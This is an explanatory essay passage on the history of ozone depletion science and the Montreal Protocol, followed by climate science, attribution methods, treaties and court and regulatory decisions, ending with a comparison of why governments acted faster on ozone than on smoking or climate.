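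Susan Solomon, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and three colleagues, including Rowland, proposed a version of the chlorine theory in 1986. In the dark Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air over the continent, which becomes cold enough (below about −78 °C) for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Most chlorine up there is normally locked in two compounds that leave ozone alone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, they react with each other:

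HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms, which attack ozone. The cycle that Molina and Rowland described in 1974 needs free oxygen atoms, and these are scarce at the height of the hole. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina published laboratory work on a cycle that does without them:

2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

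Everything except the ozone and oxygen cancels, leaving 2 O₃ → 3 O₂. The middle step requires two chlorine monoxide molecules to collide, so its rate rises with the square of their concentration. Doubling the concentration makes the step about four times as fast. This helps explain how a steady rise in CFCs could produce such a sudden loss of ozone.

Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo Station in Antarctica from August 1986. Instruments on the ground detected high levels of chlorine compounds and little nitrogen dioxide. The low nitrogen dioxide was strong evidence against the solar theory. In October the team announced from Antarctica that it suspected a chemical cause. Specialists in atmospheric circulation objected that the team had not ruled out air movements as the cause. Ground instruments also could not show much about how chlorine and ozone varied from place to place inside the hole.

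In August and September 1987, NASA flew the ER-2, a converted spy plane, from southern Chile into the ozone hole at an altitude of about 18 kilometres. It carried one instrument to measure ozone and another, built by James Anderson's group at Harvard, to measure chlorine monoxide. On 23 August, chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the plane entered the polar vortex, to hundreds of times its usual level at that height, but ozone had barely changed. By 16 September, ozone fell by more than half at the same boundary, and near the edge even small rises in one gas matched small drops in the other.

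The September flight alone left open the objection that air inside and outside the vortex might differ in ozone for some unrelated reason. The August flights largely answered this, because they had found plenty of chlorine monoxide where the ozone was still intact. The vortex air also held little nitrous oxide, so it had been sinking, while the circulation theory required it to rise. At the reaction rates chemists had measured, there was enough chlorine monoxide to destroy ozone at roughly the observed speed. Weather still mattered, since the clouds would not form without the cold vortex, but it could not explain the ozone loss without chlorine.

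That flight took place on the day the Montreal Protocol was signed in Canada by countries whose delegates did not have the results.

The scientists announced their preliminary findings on 30 September, two weeks later. Some delegates may have heard rumours from Chile, but the conference had no aircraft data.

### What the negotiators signed

The delegates relied mainly on models. An international assessment completed in 1986 had projected that CFC releases at the 1980 rate would eventually remove about 9% of the world's ozone, and by then use was growing again. In April 1987 modellers from several countries met in Würzburg, West Germany, and used their models to test the same set of possible controls. The results agreed well enough to show that a freeze alone would not protect the ozone layer. The modellers left out the Antarctic hole because none of their models could reproduce it.

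The United States had opened the talks by proposing a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%. The European Community preferred a freeze and perhaps a small cut. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the Community signed a compromise that covered five CFCs and three halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers:

- Countries would freeze their use of the five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998.
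- They would freeze halons from 1992.
- Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay the cuts by ten years.

The Montreal Protocol limited each group of gases as a whole, weighting each gas by how much ozone it destroys, so a country could cut first wherever cutting was cheapest.

Even if every country had complied and CFC use had halved, concentrations would have kept rising. A gas stops building up when the air loses as much each year as people release, and the yearly loss is proportional to the amount already there. The EPA estimated that holding concentrations level required an 85% cut, which implies that the air contained only 15% of what unchanged emissions would eventually produce. At half those emissions, concentrations would eventually have reached about 3.3 times their level at the time (50 ÷ 15).

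The treaty's other provisions mattered more in the long run. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing the controlled gases from non-members, and later rules extended the ban to products containing them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose export markets and suppliers, and a manufacturer could gain little by moving its factories there.

The negotiators also made the second cut automatic unless two-thirds of the members, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. This put the burden of proof on opponents of the cut.

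The Montreal Protocol required its members to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels. If members couldn't reach consensus, they could tighten the limits on gases already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority accounted for at least half of the consumption of controlled gases. These adjustments bound every member without further ratification. Adding a new gas required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

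### DuPont changes its position

In September 1986 the main American lobby for CFC makers and users said it would support international limits on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont took a similar position later that month. The company still saw no immediate danger. It had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further American rules receded, but said it could bring them to market in about five years if regulation made them worth selling.

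Nobody had yet established what caused the hole, so new proof cannot explain this shift. Grundmann suggests a commercial motive. American producers complained of unfair competition because they had lost most of their spray-can business to the 1978 ban while their European rivals kept theirs. A treaty would impose the same limits on everyone. The companies also had reason to fear that without a treaty the United States would act alone again, since the Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the EPA to make it regulate.

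DuPont's second change of position followed the evidence more closely. Early in 1988 three senators reminded the company of its old promise to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, whose members included a DuPont scientist, published its main findings. Nine days later the company announced it would phase out production.

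DuPont stood to profit from substitutes that sold for more than CFCs, and the treaty had already limited the future of its CFC business. But Heckert's letter suggests that the company had not already decided to act on commercial grounds. The panel's findings probably determined when DuPont acted, while the treaty and the prospect of substitutes made acting much less costly.

### What did anyone know in 1987?

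Benedick presents the Protocol as a decision made before the evidence was available. He writes that measurements during the negotiations showed neither the predicted ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live, nor any of the predicted harm. By his account, CFCs were not proven to be involved in the Antarctic hole until March 1988.

He is right about harm, but the opening of the Ozone Trends Panel's own report complicates his account of the measurements. According to the report, satellite data had suggested a worldwide decline in ozone, and ground stations had indicated a smaller but still significant decline since 1979. In October 1986 NASA and four other agencies therefore assembled more than 100 scientists to re-evaluate the data carefully and determine whether the decline was real. So when delegates met in Montreal, there were measurements of a global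 loss, but nobody knew whether they were reliable.

The panel found that the doubts were justified, because part of the satellite instrument had degraded in orbit and exaggerated the decline. After correcting for this and allowing for natural variation, the panel still found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by about 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986, with larger losses in winter.

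Grundmann objects that the panel agreed on the decline without agreeing on its causes. The panel's conclusions support him on the northern loss, for which it said only that CFCs might be wholly or partly responsible. They support Benedick on the Antarctic loss, because the panel judged that the weight of evidence strongly indicated man-made chlorine as the main cause. Grundmann's point matters because the treaty's negotiators had set out to prevent a gradual, worldwide thinning, and experts did not broadly agree on the cause of that thinning until the international assessment of 1991 attributed most of the loss at middle and high latitudes to chlorine and bromine.

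A third view is that the hole served as an alarm even though nobody could explain it. Grundmann himself writes that it focused policymakers' attention, especially because it was unexpected, and made a problem of slow thinning seem urgent. Governments that could not agree even on CFCs in spray cans in early 1985 accepted a 50% cut two and a half years later, and the hole was the most dramatic news in between. But over the same period CFC use rose, the models came to agree more closely and American industry dropped its opposition to a treaty. The negotiators also based their calculations on models that left the hole out. The hole probably made delay harder to defend, but the record does not show that it was decisive.

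Whichever view is right, the first international cuts came before conclusive evidence of either loss. The US Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 on 14 March 1988, the day before the panel published its findings.

### How the reviews tightened the treaty

The World Meteorological Organization had worked with UNEP and national agencies on ozone assessments in 1981 and 1985, before any government had to act on them. The Protocol linked such assessments to decisions about controls. By the end of 1989, its first panels had reported on the science, the effects of ozone loss, technology and economics. Scientists could by then attribute the Antarctic hole to chlorine and bromine with much more confidence. The technology panel concluded that countries could feasibly cut the five CFCs controlled by the Protocol by at least 95% by 2000.

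In London in June 1990, members agreed to phase out CFCs, the solvent carbon tetrachloride and most uses of halons by 2000, and another solvent, methyl chloroform, by 2005. They also created a fund, which China and India had made a condition of joining, to help developing countries pay for the change. Members decided to phase out CFCs after scientists had agreed on the cause of ozone loss over Antarctica, but before they had agreed on the cause elsewhere.

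The next assessment strengthened the case again with satellite data for 1979 to 1991. At 45 degrees north, ozone declined by 5.6% per decade in winter (±3.5 points) and by 2.9% in summer (±2.1 points), when people spend more time in the sun. The data showed no detectable trend at the equator. At Copenhagen in November 1992, members brought the CFC phase-out in rich countries forward to the start of 1996 and added limits on HCFCs, transitional substitutes that do less damage to ozone.

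In February 1992 NASA announced record levels of chlorine monoxide over the far north and warned that an Arctic ozone hole might form. The warning was one of the reasons for the faster timetable, and within days President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. The Arctic stratosphere then warmed, and no hole appeared that spring. The chemistry was sound, however, and severe ozone losses did occur over the Arctic in later cold years, notably 2011 and 2020.

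Benedick credits the panels with making each stronger step easier to agree on. The number of controlled substances rose from 8 to more than 90. The reviews worked partly because they also covered technology. Each round gave governments better evidence of the danger and usually a lower estimate of what it would take to avoid it. Governments could start with a cut that was too small because they had already agreed when to reconsider it.

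As the treaty phased out CFCs, many firms replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed to reduce HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. WMO expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The Protocol is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, and its Ozone Secretariat says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. Because these gases last so long, their levels in the atmosphere are falling slowly. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to what it was before the hole appeared.

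The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because the polar vortex also influences it. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. NOAA (2026) ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, more than twice the area of the United States, because the polar vortex was unusually strong. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

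Researchers separate the treaty's effect from the weather's by looking for a pattern that only falling chlorine should produce. In March 2025, an MIT-led team including Peidong Wang and Susan Solomon published such a test in *Nature*. They used climate models to predict how ozone should recover at each height and in each month as ozone-depleting gases declined, then compared this "fingerprint" with satellite records from 2005 onwards. By 2018 the match was too close to attribute to natural variation, at 95% confidence. The test depends on the models simulating natural variation properly, and large holes after 2018 weakened the signal. The match is still much stronger evidence of the treaty's effect than a run of small holes, because weather is unlikely to produce the same pattern across so many heights and months.

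Estimates of what the treaty prevented depend on assumptions about what would have happened without it. Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of the gases kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, and the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in northern summers. But at that rate production would have grown tenfold between 1987 and 2065, and governments would probably have intervened long before then. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues made a more secure comparison by looking only as far as 2013. They calculated that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by then, and ozone loss over northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%.

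WMO and UNEP's 2022 assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the 2026 edition is already out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

Recovery may come later than the 2022 dates. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that emissions of these gases are delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay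 it by up to a decade.

Air measurements have exposed breaches of the rules as well as gaps in them. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, had risen since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down on illegal production. The air now also contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than members' reports imply. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members asked the science panel to investigate why, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

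## Climate change: rising certainty and slow cuts

By 1979, eight years before they signed the Montreal Protocol, governments had a good estimate of how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet. The central estimate has hardly changed since then, while yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have nearly doubled.

### The 1979 estimate

In July 1979 nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The White House science office had asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust predictions of warming. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the surface by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way.

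The basic calculation is short. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre, and the Earth warms until it sheds that heat again:

warming = 4 ÷ λ

Here λ is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. If nothing else changed, λ would be about 3.3 and the warming about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, so the planet loses less heat per degree. A warming of 3°C corresponds to a λ of about 1.3. Lowering λ by only 0.4 raises the warming to about 4.5°C, while reducing the warming to 1.5°C would require raising λ by 1.4. Small errors in estimating the effects of water vapour, ice and especially clouds therefore change the estimated warming most at the high, dangerous end of the range.

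Charney's group searched for any overlooked effect that could make the warming negligible and found none. They also thought the oceans could absorb more heat than earlier researchers had estimated, which might delay the warming by several decades. People might therefore notice nothing until they had already released enough carbon dioxide to make a substantial change inevitable. In the foreword, Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, wrote that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

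The group did not try to predict how much fuel people would burn, and said that nobody could yet forecast regional climates. So in 1979 scientists could already say that the hazard was very likely real, but could say little about the losses it would cause or the price of avoiding them. A second Academy committee, under the physicist William Nierenberg, accepted much the same range of warming in 1983 and advised the government to learn more before moving away from fossil fuels.

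### Targets before detection

In 1988 the UN's environment and weather agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research. Scientists write its reports, and government delegates approve the summaries line by line. McSweeney (2021), in *IPCC*, describes how the panel's main statement about human influence changed between assessments.

In its first assessment, in 1990, the IPCC said that by adding greenhouse gases "humankind is capable of raising the global-average annual-mean surface-air temperature". This left open whether people had already done so. The world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, which fitted the models but could also have been natural variation. According to the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* of that year, unequivocal detection from observations was "not likely for a decade or more".

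Germany adopted a target for cutting emissions before the evidence was conclusive. In 1987 the West German parliament appointed a commission of politicians and scientists to recommend precautions for protecting the atmosphere. In 1990 the commission proposed cutting the country's carbon dioxide emissions by 30% from their 1987 level by 2005, and the government adopted a target of at least 25%. Grundmann argued in a 2007 article that the commission succeeded because its members treated the risk as reason enough for precaution, even though scientists had not yet agreed that people were changing the climate. But the target was a pledge, and Germany missed it. Its emissions fell by less than a fifth between 1990 and 2005, and much of that fall came from the collapse of East German industry.

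Nearly every government accepted the same reasoning in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which they adopted in May 1992 and opened for signature at Rio the next month. Under Article 3.3, countries should take cost-effective precautions without waiting for full scientific certainty. The wording closely matches Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, but the Convention uses "should" where the Declaration uses "shall".

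In 1992 governments formally gave up the argument that they needed certainty before acting, but the convention they agreed to required very little action. Countries had to report their emissions but did not have to cut them. Rich countries accepted only the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and by then American emissions were about 15% above that level.

### How scientists attribute warming

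Attribution means showing that an observed change was produced by a particular cause. IPCC (2007) separates it from detection, which means showing that the climate has changed by more than chance variation would explain. Certain attribution would take a controlled experiment on the climate, which is impossible, so researchers test whether the observed pattern of change fits one explanation and rules out the others. They usually work in three steps:

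1. They run climate models with one influence at a time, such as greenhouse gases, the sun or volcanic eruptions. Each produces its own fingerprint of warming and cooling across the globe and over the decades.
2. They find the mixture of fingerprints that best matches the observations.
3. They compare what is left over with the climate's internal variability, the fluctuations that occur without any outside push.

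The second step is a regression, which in simplified form looks like this:

observed change = (a × greenhouse pattern) + (b × aerosol pattern) + (c × natural pattern) + internal variability

Aerosols are fine particles, mostly from pollution, that cool the surface on balance. Researchers have detected the greenhouse pattern if the plausible range for *a*, the number that scales the modelled pattern, excludes zero. If the range includes 1, the modelled size is also about right. To attribute the warming to greenhouse gases, researchers must also show that rescaling the other patterns could not reproduce it.

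The sun is the obvious alternative explanation for the warming, but temperatures at different heights distinguish its effect from that of greenhouse gases fairly well. A brighter sun would warm both the surface and the stratosphere, whereas carbon dioxide warms the surface and cools the stratosphere. Instruments have recorded cooling in the stratosphere, though ozone loss caused much of it in the lower part.

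The method's main weakness is the third step. Thermometer records are too short to measure slow natural fluctuations well, so researchers estimate these fluctuations from long model runs. If the models underestimated natural variability, the results would look too certain. Researchers therefore compare the models' variability with observations and reconstructions of past climates.

In *Climate Change 2021*, the summary of the IPCC's latest physical science assessment, Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021) estimated that humans had caused 1.07°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and 2010–2019, almost exactly the 1.06°C that instruments recorded. They estimated that greenhouse gases alone had contributed 1.0 to 2.0°C and that aerosols and other human influences had offset up to 0.8°C. The sun and volcanoes changed the temperature by at most 0.1°C in either direction, and internal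 variability by at most 0.2°C. Even at the top of both ranges, natural causes would explain less than a third of the warming.

The IPCC uses words with fixed meanings to express probability. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. The panel's scientists lower the probability given by the statistical analysis to allow for errors that the models may share, so an IPCC "likely" is an expert judgement and usually a cautious one.

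### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The second assessment, completed in late 1995, stated that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate", but gave no probability. In December 1997, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty with binding limits. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012, and developing countries accepted no limits.

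The US Senate had already made American membership very unlikely. In July 1997 it resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign any climate treaty that bound rich countries without new commitments from developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it.

In January 2001 the IPCC judged, in the physical science part of its third assessment, that "most of the observed warming over the last 50 years" was "likely to have been due to the increase in greenhouse gas concentrations". In March President George W. Bush confirmed in a letter that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, saying that it exempted China and India and would damage the economy. He also refused in the letter to limit carbon dioxide from power stations, giving incomplete scientific knowledge as one of his reasons.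 The White House then asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. In June an Academy committee replied that greenhouse gases were accumulating because of human activities and causing temperatures to rise, though it could not rule out a significant natural contribution. The administration kept its policy. Scientific doubt had probably never been its main reason, since its objections about China and cost would have applied even if the science had been certain.

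The Kyoto Protocol came into force in 2005 without the United States. The countries that remained bound by its targets met them as a group, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe and the 2008 recession.

In 2007 the IPCC's fourth assessment found that most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century was "very likely due to the observed increase in anthropogenic greenhouse gas concentrations". The previous assessment had said "likely". At Copenhagen in December 2009 governments failed to agree on a successor to Kyoto. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, drafted an accord that recognised a limit of 2°C and invited countries to make pledges. The full conference "took note" of the accord but did not adopt it.

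The fifth assessment, in 2013, rated it "extremely likely" that people were the main cause of the warming since about 1950. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, countries set a common goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country must submit a plan and renew it every five years, but has no duty to achieve it. Grundmann calls this "pledge and review". The legal obligation to cut emissions had therefore weakened since Kyoto, while the evidence had strengthened. In exchange, almost every country took part, including China, by then the largest emitter.

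The sixth assessment, in 2021, dropped the language of probability: "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land." McSweeney recounts that Luxembourg's delegates proposed the word "unequivocal" and that Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it at first. Saudi Arabia agreed after a small editorial change, so every government on the panel approved the sentence.

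The table lists these steps alongside world emissions from fossil fuels and cement. The figures up to 2021 come from the Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), converted from tonnes of carbon. The 2026 figure is a projection. Unlike the earlier figures, it subtracts the carbon dioxide that cement reabsorbs, so the table slightly understates the rise in emissions.

| Year | Evidence | Policy | Emissions (billion tonnes of CO₂) |
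|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report: about 3°C for doubled CO₂ | None | 19.5 |
| 1990 | People are "capable" of warming the climate | German national target | 22.7 |
| 1992 | | UN convention, no required cuts | 22.5 |
| 1995 | "Discernible human influence" | | 23.5 |
| 1997 | | Kyoto Protocol | 24.4 |
| 2001 | "Likely" | United States rejects Kyoto | 25.7 |
| 2007 | "Very likely" | | 31.5 |
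| 2009 | | Copenhagen pledges | 31.5 |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely" | | 35.3 |
| 2015 | | Paris Agreement | 35.4 |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" | | 36.9 |
| 2026 | | United States repeals its endangerment finding | 38.2 |

Emissions grew fastest while experts were becoming more certain about climate change. They rose by 37% between 2001 and 2013, and coal accounted for about 60% of the increase. China burned most of the additional coal, and the Kyoto Protocol did not limit its emissions.

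The evidence that people were warming the climate probably became conclusive between 2001 and 2007. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes examined the abstracts of 928 papers on climate change and found none that rejected the IPCC's view of the cause. Governments had already adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, so, as with ozone, they agreed on a binding rule before experts fully agreed on the hazard. But the protocol did not bind the countries whose emissions mattered most.

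Scientists were much slower to agree on how bad the problem would be. In 2013 the IPCC gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely warming from doubled carbon dioxide, the same range Charney and colleagues had given 34 years earlier. The panel had raised the bottom of the range to 2°C in 2007 but lowered it again in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Before 2021, Grundmann objected that the earlier, wider range allowed anything from a minimal problem to a catastrophe, and that the consensus covered only the claim that people were causing warming.

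He has a point that the IPCC's rising confidence could add only a little to the case for action. Under the break-even rule, raising the probability of a hazard from 90% to 99% increases the expected benefit of action by only a tenth. When the IPCC moved from "very likely" to "unequivocal", officials learned little about whether the damage would be mild or ruinous, or whether cutting emissions would cost 1% or 10% of income. Wide uncertainty about the damage is still a poor argument for delay, because the expected loss includes the worst cases as well as the mild ones.

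### What Exxon's scientists projected

Some of the companies with the most to lose from climate policy had good forecasts early on. In January 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes published a study in *Science* of the warming projections recorded by scientists at Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999. They searched more than a hundred internal documents and peer-reviewed papers by company scientists, and found projections of global temperature in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1982 and five papers from 1985 to 2003.

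Supran and his colleagues digitised the graphs and compared them with temperatures measured later. In one test they compared the projected and observed rates of warming over time. In another they compared the amount of warming with the change in heat-trapping gases, so that a wrong guess about future fuel use would not make a sound climate model fail. They counted a projection as accurate if it agreed with the observations within the margins of error.

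Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on how the researchers scored them. Some summaries misreport this range as the accuracy of each forecast, or of the company's forecasts on average. The study measured how closely the projections fit the observations with a separate "skill score", on which a perfect projection gets 100%. The average score was 72%. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C. They also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC's wording, "discernible" in 1995 and "likely" in 2001, fits that forecast well.

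The company's leaders said something different in public. In October 1997, two months before the Kyoto conference, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry meeting in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than 20 years earlier. He added that waiting another 20 years to act was highly unlikely to significantly affect temperatures in the middle of the 21st century.

Exxon cast doubt on climate science much as the cigarette companies had on their own critics' research, but it kept less of its research secret. Its projections matched those of university and government scientists, some reproduced outsiders' models, and several appeared in publicly available journals, so governments had the information. The study is strong evidence that Exxon's public doubts contradicted its own research, but it cannot show how much those doubts slowed policy. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone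 and argues that its critics present an ordinary internal debate as a settled corporate view.

### What has changed

Emissions are about 70% higher than in 1990, but that rise alone doesn't show that the evidence had no effect. The world economy has grown much faster than emissions, and emissions growth has slowed sharply. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) reports that total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from clearing forests, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before.

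The largest single change is the fall in the cost of alternatives to fossil fuels. For decades, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the world's total installed capacity has doubled. Capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt in 2000 to about 1,000 in 2022, or about ten doublings. At that rate the price would have fallen by about 89%, and the actual fall was larger. Battery packs for electric cars have also become about 90% cheaper since 2010.

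Climate policy deserves part of the credit. Germany passed a law in 1990 that made utilities buy renewable electricity, and from 2000 it guaranteed solar producers a price far above the market rate for 20 years. German households paid heavily for this, and the resulting demand helped manufacturers, increasingly in China, expand and cut costs. Other motives mattered too. China wanted an export industry and cleaner air, and Grundmann notes that some European countries began saving energy after the oil crisis of the 1970s, before climate was a political issue.

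National laws have also had effects that treaties alone did not. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set legally binding limits on emissions for successive five-year periods and set up an independent committee to advise on them. British emissions are now less than half their 1990 level, and the last coal-fired power station closed in 2024. The European Union has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005 and lowers the cap every year. Laws can also be undone. In 2022 the US Congress passed the country's largest package of clean energy subsidies, but a new Congress repealed much of it in 2025.

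Projections of warming have come down as a result. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme expected policies then in force to lead to 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Its 2025 estimate was 2.8°C, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges in full. Some of the drop comes from changes in method, and all these figures are well above the Paris goal.

The newest emissions figures are mixed. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), written by two climate scientists, reports a projected 0.4% fall in fossil-fuel emissions, with a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Much of the fall comes from a drop in oil use after the conflict with Iran closed the strait of Hormuz, so it may not last. Emissions fell in China, the United States and the European Union and rose by 4.4% in India. Total emissions still reached a record 43.3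 billion tonnes because of peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia, which a strong El Niño made worse.

The growth of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, which is still not enough for a lasting decline in emissions. At the current rate, according to Carbon Brief, the world will emit enough within four years to take warming past 1.5°C.

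Evidence therefore changed policy, but slowly and indirectly. Few governments responded to the IPCC's growing certainty by forcing their citizens to burn much less fuel. Many more paid for alternatives, which lowered the cost of acting. Under the break-even rule, a 90% fall in cost strengthens the case for acting far more than a few extra percentage points of probability.

### A court opinion and an American repeal

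Courts have given the evidence more weight than most treaty negotiators did. In March 2023, urged by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. In a unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025, the court accepted the IPCC's reports as the best available science. It held that every state, whether or not it belongs to the climate treaties, has a duty to use all means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate.

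The judges also narrowed the freedom that the Paris Agreement had seemed to leave. A country may choose its own plan, but the plan must reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing to the 1.5°C goal. A country that fails to control emissions, for example by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing new exploration, may be committing a wrongful act and may owe compensation to countries it has injured. The injured country would have to show a sufficiently direct link between the act and the damage, which the court thought difficult but not impossible. Nobody can enforce the advisory opinion directly, so its practical effect depends on whether national and international courts adopt its reasoning in later cases.

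In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA then had to decide whether these gases could reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare, unless the science was too uncertain for a reasoned judgement. In December 2009 the agency found that they do. This endangerment finding required it to limit emissions from new vehicles and became the basis for much of American climate regulation. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012.

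In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to repeal the 2009 finding. The proposal relied partly on a draft report by five scientists and economists who doubted how serious the threat was. That September the National Academies replied that the finding had been accurate and that even stronger evidence now supported it. The EPA rescinded the finding anyway on 12 February 2026, along with every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles that depended on it (Johansson 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*).

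By then the agency had stopped relying on the sceptics' report. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a commentary by an opponent of the finding, quotes a July court filing from states, cities and environmental groups challenging the repeal. They complain that the EPA dropped the report from its final rule and replaced it with a new analysis, which the public had no chance to examine, to show that regulating vehicles would be "futile". The agency's main argument was the legal one that Congress had never authorised it to regulate vehicle emissions on the basis of their effect on the global climate.

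Neither argument depends on denying that people are warming the planet. The legal argument is about who may act, and the futility argument is about how much one country's vehicles can change, so stronger evidence about the cause of warming would not have answered either. Conclusive evidence did not protect a policy that a new administration wanted to end. The finding had lasted 16 years mainly because a statute and a court decision supported it, and the outcome now depends on whether judges still read the statute the same way.

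In September 2026 the EPA also repealed most of its limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. Opponents have challenged both decisions in the federal appeals court in Washington. Johansson reports that neither case had produced a final ruling by 8 December.

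## Why governments acted faster on ozone than on smoking or climate

American regulators banned most CFC sprays four years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Congress did not require warnings on cigarette packets until 15 years after the 1950 studies linking smoking to lung cancer. The first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases came into force 26 years after the Charney report. Most writers who try to explain the difference compare only ozone and climate. Smoking is a useful third case because several explanations that fit those two don't fit it.

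### Scientific agreement

Benedick, the political scientist Peter Haas and Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP during the ozone talks, all give much of the credit to scientists who could, in Grundmann's summary, "speak with one voice". Haas calls such a group an epistemic community, meaning a network of specialists who share values, standards of evidence and beliefs about causes, and who pursue common policy goals.

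In the early 1980s, six bodies issued separate reports on ozone. In an interview that appears in Grundmann (2002), *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, the NASA scientist Robert Watson recalled that industry looked at the differences between the reports more than at what they had in common. Watson wanted scientists to speak with a single voice, so he persuaded researchers from several countries to write one report, which came out in 1986. The founders of the IPCC copied the approach two years later.

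Grundmann (2006), in *Ozone and climate*, concludes that ambitious policy does not require scientific consensus, and that public expectations and pressure from leading countries are crucial. He rejects what he calls the linear model, in which scientists reduce uncertainty until they agree and politicians then turn the agreement into policy. Under that model, stronger agreement should produce stronger rules, but he thinks ozone and climate show the opposite. Governments restricted CFCs on the basis of disputed models, and signed the Montreal Protocol before there was an accepted explanation of the ozone hole. Climate negotiators had far more scientific agreement and settled for modest cuts.

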